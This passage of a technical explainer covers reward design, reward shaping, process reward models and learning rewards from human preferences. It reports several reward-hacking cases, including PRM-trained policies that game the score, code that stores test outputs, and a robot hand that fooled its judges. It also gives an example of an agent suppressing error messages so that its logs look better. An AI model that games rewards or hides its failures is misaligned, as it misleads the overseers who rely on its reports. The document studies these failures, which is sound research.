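Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for faulty rewards, most of which a designer can run without training anything. One is to work out which outcomes receive equal reward. For example, if a driving reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 1,000 for a crash, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 1,000 kilometres. The designer can then ask whether anyone would accept that crash rate. Another check is whether the reward ranks pairs of trajectories as people do. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this check into a numerical score, which is only as reliable as the preferences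 people give.

### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and two famous failures

A *sparse* reward is zero almost everywhere, such as 1 point for reaching a goal and nothing before that. A *dense* reward gives information at nearly every step, as the walking reward does. Sparse rewards are easier to get right because they measure only the outcome, but a policy that never reaches the goal by chance learns nothing from them. In *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023), policies for a simulated two-legged walker came close to their best reward after about 200,000 steps when trained with dense terms, and took longer with the sparse reward. How much a dense reward helps depends on how often the starting policy already succeeds, which matters a great deal for pretrained models.

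*Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to a sparse reward to guide learning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a bicycle rider to balance and then to reach a goal. In an early version, they rewarded riding towards the goal and did not penalise riding away from it. The rider went round in circles, collecting the bonus on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

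In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. One version of the reward increased with the height of the red brick's underside, because lifting the brick raises its underside. Turning the brick upside down also raises its underside, and the arm learned to flip the brick without lifting it.

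### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of shaping that avoids the bicycle's problem. The designer picks a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is. On every move from state s to state s′, the policy gets the ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount. To see what this does, add up the discounted bonuses over a run of T steps:

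$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens at every state in between, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

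A small loop shows the difference from the bicycle's bonus. Let A, B and C be three places, each nearer the goal than the last. From C the rider can go on to the goal, which pays 10 points and ends the run, or turn back to A. The discount is 0.9, and the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 5 and 10. The naive bonus pays 5 points for any move towards the goal:

| Move | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
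|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to C | 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| C to the goal | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

With the naive bonus, one lap is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 points, and circling forever is worth 9.5/(1 − 0.9³), about 35. Riding straight to the goal is worth 5 + 4.5 + 0.81 × 15, about 21.7, so the best policy is to circle. With the potential-based bonus, a lap is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. Riding to the goal is worth 8.1, the same as without shaping, because the −10 on arrival cancels the bonuses that the rider collected on the way.

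Taking back the bonus in the same way would remove the incentive to flip the Lego brick. The arm would get a bonus for raising the underside, then lose a little of it at every step while the brick stayed flipped.

Shaping doesn't change the best policy, whatever Φ is, but it can speed up learning because the algorithm has to estimate advantages from limited data. Shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the true advantage stays the same. But if Φ is close to the real value function, the shaped reward for a single step is already a fair estimate of the advantage, and the algorithm can learn from that step without waiting for the end of the run. The branching method of Kazemnejad and colleagues subtracts a solution's estimated chance of success before a step from its estimated chance after it, which is exactly the form of this shaped reward with γ = 1. A poor choice of Φ, however, can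 slow learning down.

### Checking an answer

Hand-written rewards for text usually start with a checker. For a mathematics problem, the program finds the final answer in the response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the known solution. If the conversion doesn't treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, the checker marks some correct solutions wrong, and training then makes them less likely. The checker also compares only final answers, so a response that reaches the right one through two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks.

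Unit tests check code on a limited number of inputs, so a program that stores the expected outputs can pass them all, and current models find such exploits.

The checker needs the answer in a predictable place, so developers often add a format term to the reward. DeepSeek-AI gave R1-Zero one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. For R1 it added a term for the share of the reasoning written in the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. That term made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy. It is a style term in the roboticists' sense, and it competes with the task reward as a penalty on torque does.

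A length penalty involves the same trade-off as the one between walking and standing still. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens. If it works for 5,000 tokens and is right 60% of the time, it averages 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If it guesses in 100 tokens and is right 20% of the time, it averages 0.19, so training would teach it to guess. With half the penalty per token, working the problem out averages 0.35 and guessing 0.195. The right penalty depends on how hard the problem is, so a single fixed weight will be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

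### Rewarding parts of a response

A checker gives one number at the end. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reward a language model receives in RLHF has the same form. It is zero for every token except the last, apart from a KL penalty that carries no information about quality. This reward is sparse, and shaping it is as tempting as it was with the bicycle.

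A language model can't use the bicycle's exploit in its original form, because every token makes the text longer and the model can never return to an earlier prefix to collect the same bonus twice. But it can still earn more by adding steps. If each reasoning step that looks sound earns 0.8 points, a five-step solution earns 4 points and the same solution padded to 50 steps earns 40.

Potential-based shaping removes this incentive too, but the final state needs more attention than it does with robots. The leftover term in the sum above is γ^T Φ(s_T). For a walking robot with a discount of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, γ^T is about 0.00004, so this term hardly matters. Language-model training normally has no discount, so all of Φ(s_T) stays in the total. Unless the designer sets Φ(s_T) to zero for every finished response, it becomes part of the goal.

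With GRPO, potential-based shaping has no effect if the potential is built correctly. Every response to a prompt starts from the same state, so shaping shifts every response's total reward by the same constant, and subtracting the group average removes that constant. Shaping can speed up learning only if the algorithm gives different tokens different credit, as PPO does.

Chan and colleagues divide the reward model's score for a response among its tokens. Each token's share matches the attention weight the reward model gives it, which governs how much the token contributes to the result. They present this as potential-based shaping. More simply, it is safe because, in the version they use in practice, the token rewards add up to the response's original score, so the differences in total reward between responses stay the same. They report faster and more stable training.

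Later results are less uniform. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out each token's share of the reward by masking tokens and measuring how the score changed, and searched for the best mix of several such methods. They compared nine dense versions, including Chan and colleagues' method, with the ordinary sparse reward. A language model judged the responses against those of the model before RL. On one set of dialogue prompts, all nine dense versions had higher win rates (51.0% to 57.6%) than the sparse reward (48.7%). On the other, the dense versions' win rates ranged from 51.1% to 64.8%, with five above the sparse reward's 57.6% and four below it. Spreading the reward can help, but the choice of method matters about as much as the decision to spread it.

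#### Process reward models

A *process reward model* (PRM) is a network trained to score each step of a worked solution. Unlike the methods above, which divide up an existing score, a PRM provides new information. For example, it can in principle mark the third line of a proof as wrong even when the final answer is right. Training a PRM on human judgements takes far more detailed labelling than marking whole responses, and the trained model is still a proxy whose scores can be wrong.

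Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what happens when a PRM is the only reward. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, in separate runs with two published PRMs. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, and they used its score for the last step as the reward. Qwen's is designed to find the first error, and they used its lowest score for any step. Neither rule rewards padding the way adding up the scores would.

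Both runs failed. With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the share of correct answers never went above 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because the reward depended on the lowest-scoring step in a solution, each additional step risked lowering it, and the policy avoided mathematical errors by writing no mathematics.

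The Skywork run produced long, elaborate and mistaken solutions. To find out how much of the reward came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions to unseen problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from training.

A test without any training would have missed this. When the team rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores from a larger Skywork PRM changed by only 0.02 on average, which looks like robustness to style. The test did reveal other weaknesses. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the score by only 0.15 on average with Skywork, and deleting the question lowered it by only 0.07 with Qwen. A direct attack gave yet another ranking. Adding a string of 100 tokens chosen by an optimiser to flawed solutions raised the small Skywork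 PRM's score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the same attack failed on Qwen's PRM, which had collapsed fastest in training.

Skywork's last-step score equals its starting score plus the change at each step, so it is a potential, but it doesn't meet the shaping theorem's requirement of being zero at the end. If the PRM had served as a potential that met this requirement, added to an answer checker's reward, its mistakes would have cancelled out of the total and only the checker's verdict would have separated one response from another. Tiwari and colleagues likewise recommend combining step scores with a check on the outcome.

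Their experiment is a harsh test in one respect, because the model could solve almost none of the problems and an answer checker would also have given it very little to learn from. The runs show that these PRMs give high scores to wrong solutions once a policy is trained against them. They don't show whether step scores help a model that is already right some of the time.

### Language models that write robot rewards

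Roboticists have started to hand the trial and error of writing rewards to language models. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code with the reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards as Python programs. The system trained a policy with each one that ran, kept the reward whose policy did best at the task, and sent GPT-4 a summary of how each term in that reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 revised versions, and the process repeated for five rounds in all. In one example, GPT-4 made the term for rotating an object steeper and added a penalty for spinning it too fast. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per task, training up to 400 policies for each.

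On 24 of 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka had an advantage because it could consult the task's success measure after every round, and the same measure decided the final result. The human-written rewards also had an advantage, because the training settings had been tuned to suit them.

A language model's single attempt at writing a reward is unreliable. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had language models invent the success measure as well as the reward. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but only from the best of several runs, because the average candidate failed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, in which the best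 of eight rewards led to 89% success and the worst to none.

That paper compares six such methods with equal amounts of policy training. Further rounds brought diminishing gains, probably because the language models, like human engineers, were mostly adjusting the coefficients of a weighted sum. Of 30 design choices the team tested, including many of its own ideas, only four clearly helped, and these were simple ones, such as keeping the policy from its best point in training instead of its last.

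Two members of the team also watched the trained policies and rated whether the robot had done the job. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark's score on table-top tasks for a robot arm (a correlation of 0.78), but less well on tasks in which a robot cares for a person (0.36) and on tasks for a humanoid robot (0.26). One policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

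The benchmarks' hand-written rewards were partly at fault. Nine of the 67 learned humanoid policies earned at least three quarters of the available score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the team wrote two controllers by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks on the spot, and both scored about as well on the benchmark's formulas for walking and crawling. There were only two raters, both from the team, but these cases are clear enough that more raters are hardly needed. As with a backflip, people can recognise a proper walk much more easily than they can write a formula for it.

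## Learning the reward from human judgements

People can demonstrate the behaviour they want, correct the system while it acts, score an attempt, or say which of two attempts is better, instead of writing a formula for the reward. An algorithm can learn from any of these, but they take very different amounts of effort, and the effort also differs between robots and text.

### Four ways to give feedback

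*Demonstrations* carry the most information. To demonstrate a task for a robot, someone has to operate the machine. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) started from policies trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations per task. Some behaviour cannot be demonstrated this way, because no operator can steer the twelve joints of a walking robot by hand fifty times a second. For text, anyone who can do the task can write a demonstration, but writing a good one takes as much skill as the task itself.

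*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much demonstrations help by training agents on nine video games. Adding demonstrations to human comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In two games that require a lot of exploration, agents trained from comparisons alone made no progress because they rarely did anything worth preferring.

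*Corrections* to a robot's behaviour require a person to watch the whole attempt with the controls at hand, whereas an editor can correct a text at any time after it is written.

People give scores inconsistently. Ziegler and colleagues found that raters struggled to express fine distinctions as absolute numbers. Even exact scores may be a poor training signal. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward predictor on the exact total reward of each clip of a simulated robot, it did much worse than one trained on comparisons, probably because the totals varied widely in size.

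A comparison between two options carries at most one bit of information, but it is easy to make. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two video clips. Text takes longer because raters have to read it. The 64,832 comparisons collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* took thousands of hours, or minutes per comparison, even though the summaries were under 50 tokens long.

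### Learning from pairs of video clips

Christiano and colleagues' method runs three processes at once. The policy acts in a simulator and learns from a predicted reward, without access to the true one. A program cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's trajectories and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". A separate network, the reward predictor, learns from these answers.

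For the robot tasks, the predictor is a small network that gives a number to each time step, and a clip's score R is the sum of those numbers. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

If two options have equal scores, the formula predicts a 50% preference for each. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scored option, and if they differ by 3, it predicts 95%. This is much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Training adjusts the predictor to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

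People sometimes press the wrong key, however, and they do so even when one clip is obviously better. At a difference of 10, the formula gives the worse clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip would pull the predictor a long way. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random:

$$P'(1 \succ 2) = 0.9\,P(1 \succ 2) + 0.05$$

A difference of 1 now predicts a preference of 71%, and no difference, however large, predicts more than 95%.

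The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Adding 5 to the reward at every time step therefore changes no prediction, because the clips are equally long. The addition could still change what the policy learns if a run ends when the robot falls, since a positive reward at every step favours staying up and a negative one favours falling quickly. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also made all runs the same length, mainly because ending a run at a fall would have given the policy information about the task that did not come from human judgements.

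#### Eight robot tasks and 700 comparisons

The team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to walking on four legs. For each task, people spent less than an hour comparing 700 pairs of clips, at three to five seconds per pair. With these comparisons, the method nearly matched RL trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable.

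The team also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. Training on a reward learned from 1,400 of the program's labels worked slightly better than training on the true reward, probably because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually comes just before high reward, a form of reward shaping. On the four-legged task, however, human labels clearly beat the program's, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot standing upright.

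The results with human judges come from one run per task, and an author was the judge for two of the tasks. The team had removed the benchmark's penalties on large torques because a viewer can't see torque in a video. An engineer who used human judgements to train a walking reward would still have to write the torque term by hand.

#### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, using 700 of the program's labels per run. Judging single frames instead of clips gave much worse results for the same number of labels. The full method uses an *ensemble* of three reward predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. It averages their outputs to get the reward, and selects the pairs on which their predictions differ most for people to compare. Choosing pairs this way hurt performance on some tasks, and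 Ibarz and colleagues later went back to choosing them at random.

Collecting all the labels at the start worked badly, because as the policy learned, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the predictor's guesses about them were poor. In the video game Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the predictor can overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, which draws the policy towards them. People can catch this early if they keep labelling new behaviour during training, and they needed to see only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

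### The backflip

The best-known result of the project is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick. In words, it was:

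$$\text{backward spin} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{joint power} + 0.05\,\text{backward speed})$$

This formula also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one. For example, it has no term for landing upright, while the people comparing clips could favor clips with an upright landing.

This is a single behaviour, and the researchers who designed the method judged both the clips and the result. The formula also has advantages, since anyone can read it, change a coefficient and reuse it without new labels. Still, the example shows why comparisons appealed to people working on language, since a good answer is much harder to put into a formula than a backflip. According to the same announcement, a learned reward is only as good as the evaluator's view of the task, and one robot hand fooled its judges by only appearing to grasp an object.

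### From clips to written responses

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019. Their raters read four continuations of a passage and picked the best. With four options, the formula gives each a probability equal to its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Five thousand such choices were enough to make stories more cheerful or more descriptive. Raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness.

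A small network that starts from random weights can't score prose, so Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from the pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. Raters also judged whole responses instead of fragments, so the learned reward became sparse, with one number per response instead of one per time step.

Two robot clips usually start from different situations, so a judge may have to weigh a good recovery from a stumble against an average stretch of steady walking. Two responses from a language model are always compared on the same prompt, which makes the choice cleaner but gives no information about how an answer to one prompt compares with an answer to another. A reward model that added 5 to the score of every response to a particular prompt would fit the data equally well. This does little harm, because the RL stage also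 depends only on how responses to the same prompt compare.

#### Labels in batches

Ziegler and colleagues initially collected labels throughout training, following Christiano and colleagues' results. With this setup, a fault in the labelling, the reward model or the RL would stop the whole system. Careless raters were also a problem, because the reward model might already have learned from their answers by the time the team noticed them. They concluded that it was better to work in batches: collect labels, train the reward model, train the policy while the reward model stays fixed, and then repeat. Stiennon and colleagues did this in the 2020 summarisation project.

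Labels collected only at the start had failed for robots and Pong. A robot that begins with random weights ends up behaving nothing like it did in its first clips, so the early labels stop being useful. They stay useful for longer with text because a language model already writes fluently before RL, and the KL penalty keeps its responses close to those the reward model has seen. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, labels collected beforehand worked as well as labels collected during training. For summaries, the later labels seemed to help, although the team warned that the difference could be mostly noise. Collecting labels in batches therefore reduces the problem, but a policy that trains for long enough against a fixed reward model can still start producing responses that the model doesn't judge accurately.

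#### Raters who disagree

The contractors who judged simulated robots had clear criteria. For Hopper, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and height decided close cases. There is no such rule for judging text, and Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on the best of four options only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on summaries.

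The raters also liked summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and included nothing about copying. The trained model became what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". For news articles, it copied 98% of its sentences from the source, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time.

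Stiennon and colleagues put much more work into their raters, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and dismissing the least accurate. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Taking the majority of three raters' answers made the labels more reliable, but the team usually paid for one answer per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Removing the answers of weaker raters didn't improve the reward model.

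Some of the remaining disagreement is error and some is a real difference in taste, but the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose six in ten raters always prefer a brief answer and the other four always prefer a detailed one. The reward model learns a difference of 0.41 in favour of the brief answer, the same as it would if every rater were close to indifferent. RL then moves the policy towards brief answers for everyone.

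There is also no physical outcome that could settle the matter. Christiano and colleagues could compare their learned reward with the simulator's true one, but a text developer can only ask more people. Ziegler and colleagues call it perilous to evaluate a model with the raters who trained it, because the model may just have learned those raters' habits. The difficulty grew with InstructGPT because Ouyang and colleagues used prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's system, so their raters had to judge whatever people asked for instead of one familiar task.

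### Feedback from a model with written principles

Developers now use programs to check answers where they can, and often use reward models for the rest, as DeepSeek-AI did in the last stage of training R1. Many of the judgements used to train those reward models come from other language models. Anthropic popularised this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model chooses the better of two responses according to a principle written by people. Its choices are then used to train a reward model, as human choices would be.

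*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) gives a typical prompt. The judging model receives a conversation and two possible responses, and must pick the one that better fits a single principle, regardless of their other qualities. It may reply only with "A" or "B".

Asking about one principle at a time makes each judgement simpler and lets a developer see which principle a response violates. But the developer then has to choose weights to combine the results, as designers of walking rewards do. For example, the developer must decide whether a large gain in helpfulness outweighs a small loss in accuracy. A human rater who picks the better of two responses makes that decision implicitly.

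A judging model is fast and cheap, and it can apply the same instruction to millions of pairs. But its mistakes are also consistent, so collecting more labels doesn't average them out the way it does with independent mistakes by many human raters. People still supply the values by writing the principles and choosing the judge.

### What people judge when they compare

The Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues use it, assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. In one of their examples, the first clip ends with a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, so it has lost no reward. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip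 has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the second.

Their alternative uses *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The stars mean that the value, Q and advantage refer to the best possible policy, not the current one. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret. The preference formula is the same, except that negative regret replaces the sum of rewards.

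Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, and people compare two clips of two steps each. In the first clip the agent walks towards the goal, and in the second it walks away. Both clips total −2 points, so the reward-sum model predicts that 50% of people will prefer each. Each step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

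Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world. Regret predicted them better than the sum of rewards did, and the resulting policies matched the intended goal better. The regret model relies on judges recognising good decisions, which they are less likely to do in a field they don't know. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge by either regret or summed rewards, depending on their instructions. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which pushes them towards adding up rewards. One grid world is therefore not enough evidence to say how people judge robots or essays in general.

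#### Why the older assumption still worked

If people do judge by regret, a predictor fitted with the older formula learns the best policy's advantage, although its designers call the result a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this mistake is mostly harmless. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and all others have negative advantages. A policy that maximises the sum of advantages therefore always chooses the best action, so the best policy doesn't change.

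The advantage equals the shaped reward of Ng, Harada and Russell when the potential is the best policy's value function, so it makes learning unusually easy. The risk comes from errors in the estimate. If the predictor gives slightly positive scores to the steps of a loop, the policy can keep collecting them by repeating the loop, like the bicycle rider in the previous section.

A correct advantage also makes the RL stage unnecessary, because the system can simply take the highest-scoring action in each state. *Contrastive preference learning*, a method from 2023, takes this further and skips the separate predictor. In a version of RL that also rewards randomness, the best policy's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its action probabilities:

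$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Here α sets how strongly randomness is rewarded. Substituting the right-hand side into the preference formula gives a training objective for the policy itself. The policy can then be trained on the comparisons with supervised learning. DPO does much the same for single responses, but measures probabilities relative to those of a reference policy.

#### What this means for conversations

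The dispute does not matter when a language model writes one answer to one question. Both responses start from the same prompt and come to an end, and the transitions are deterministic, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The two models of human judgement therefore make the same prediction.

The difference between a reward and an advantage matters in a conversation. A rater compares two possible replies in the middle of a chat, and developers then train the model to maximise the score of each reply separately. If the score is a reward, this training ignores everything that happens after the reply, as though the discount factor between turns were zero. Knox and colleagues point out that the practice makes sense if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the later consequences. For example, a clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately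 but may lead to a much better answer two turns later.

That defence holds only if raters think about where each reply will lead, because their judgements then supply something like an advantage. If they instead pick the reply that is more pleasant to read, the model will learn to please in the short term, so the instructions to raters matter as much as the formula.

### Taking over from a robot

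Many roboticists have a person take over when a real robot is about to fail. The intervention shows that the robot was heading for failure and demonstrates one way to avoid it.

Imitating an intervention, the most obvious way to use it, can make the policy worse. In a phone-charger insertion task, Zhao and colleagues tested DAgger, a standard method that adds people's corrections to the examples a policy imitates. The policy succeeded 90% of the time before the extra training and 63% afterwards.

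Zhao and colleagues' own method, BEE, leaves a pretrained vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust the movements it proposes. A second network learns how a person would correct each proposal, and how consistent those corrections are for each joint. RL then maximises the task reward, subject to a limit on the distance from the predicted correction:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le 0.3$$

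Here D is the number of values in the action, a_i is the policy's choice for one of them, â_i is the predicted correction and σ_i is the spread of people's corrections. On the charger task, the spread was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent. The same deviation therefore counts about nine times as much on the most consistent joint, and the policy has more freedom where people's corrections vary more.

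The team compared BEE with two other methods that keep the pretrained model fixed. RLT also uses interventions, but treats the person's action as if the model had proposed it. DSRL steers the model by changing its random input and uses no interventions. Each method had the same number of robot attempts, 90 per real task. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Phone charging | Snack hanging | Cloth aligning | Bowl placing (simulated) | Average |
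|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 90.0 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 38.8 |
| DSRL | 93.3 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 42.1 |
| RLT | 58.3 | 21.7 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 57.5 |
| BEE | 100.0 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 91.2 |

The person controlled the robot for 30.5% of the training steps with BEE and 49.0% with RLT. The gain on snack hanging is too large to be due to chance, since each figure comes from 60 trials. But the method still takes a lot of human time. On the cloth task, the person controlled the robot for 65% of the training steps.

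#### When the person struggles too

*ROVE* (2026) uses human corrections to a humanoid robot, which even skilled operators make badly at first. The operator wears a motion-capture suit and a headset, cannot feel what the robot touches, and takes over when the robot is already in an awkward position. Operators typically hesitate or pull the hand back before making progress. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

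The method trains a critic on the robot's own attempts, the interventions and videos of people doing the task. When similar situations led to both good and bad outcomes, the critic gives more weight to the good ones, so that a badly executed intervention doesn't give a recoverable situation a low value. The policy then learns the movements that the critic rates highly, instead of copying everything the operator did.

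Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. Each whiteboard figure is based on 20 trials, so the rise is from 9 successes to 16, and each toaster figure is based on 30. In attempts where operators intervened, they controlled the robot for 25.5% of the time on the whiteboard task and 4.5% on the toaster task. On both tasks, a policy that directly imitated the interventions again did worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and the robot picked up the operators' hesitation.

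### Interventions in text

A language model that writes a single answer hardly needs interventions of this kind, because nothing goes wrong while a rater thinks. The rater can read to the end, go back to the first mistake, rewrite that sentence and let the model continue from there. Samanta and colleagues' method similarly cuts a failed solution before its first wrong step, but the model looks for the mistake itself and nobody writes the correction.

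A closer match is a language model that works as an agent, editing files and running commands. Suppose a user stops it, undoes a change, types the right command and lets it carry on. Like the robot's operator, the user has marked a situation as bad and shown how to recover from it. Such takeovers happen during ordinary use, so they could provide training data with little extra effort.

The robot results give reasons not to imitate users' commands directly. A user who takes over from the agent may spend the first few commands finding out what it has done, much as the humanoid operator goes through an adaptation stage. Users will also fix the same fault in different ways. BEE measures such variation as a spread around an average joint position, but commands can't be averaged. A developer would have to compare what the fixes achieve, for example by running the same tests after each.

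The absence of an intervention is also harder to interpret with a language-model agent. A robot's supervisor watches the whole attempt, so an uninterrupted stretch probably looked acceptable. A user may leave an agent running for hours and never open the file it broke. If training treats everything the user didn't interrupt as approved, it will reward mistakes the user didn't notice.

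## Checking what the judge can and cannot see

A user can't object to a broken file without opening it, and judges of video clips have also missed faults they couldn't see. In 2017, a simulated robot hand fooled OpenAI's judges by moving between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

### The hand in front of the ball

A camera projects everything on a straight line from the lens onto the same spot in the picture, so a hand well in front of a ball can look almost the same as a hand closed around it.

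Early in training, the hand moves mostly at random and sometimes passes between the camera and the ball. A judge will reasonably prefer that clip to one where the hand misses altogether. The reward predictor learns to give such positions a high reward, and the policy moves the hand there more often. A real grasp is harder because the hand must also be at the right distance and close its fingers. It looks no better to the judge, so it gets no more reward, and training settles on the easier behaviour. This can happen even if the policy has no concept of a judge and no plan to fool one.

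More comparisons would not have helped, because everyone looking through that camera tends to make the same mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped judges estimate depth and tell hovering from grasping when they made their comparisons.

### Looking good and being good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of the problem. Let G(s) be the true return of a trajectory s, by the judge's own standards. The judge sees only an observation O(s), such as a video or a log, and forms a belief B about which trajectories could have produced it. To the judge, the trajectory looks as good as the average return under that belief:

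$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The comparisons depend only on this apparent return, so even with unlimited data, RLHF finds the policy that looks best.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, and the judge reads the log. Suppose the installation works half the time. The judge gives 10 points for a working package, 0 for doing nothing, −2 for a failure with a visible error, and −6 for a hidden failure, because someone must track it down later. Doing nothing and hiding a failure both leave an empty log. If the judge believes that one empty log in ten hides a failure, it values an empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 points.

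| Behaviour | True average | Average as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 | 4 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 4.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

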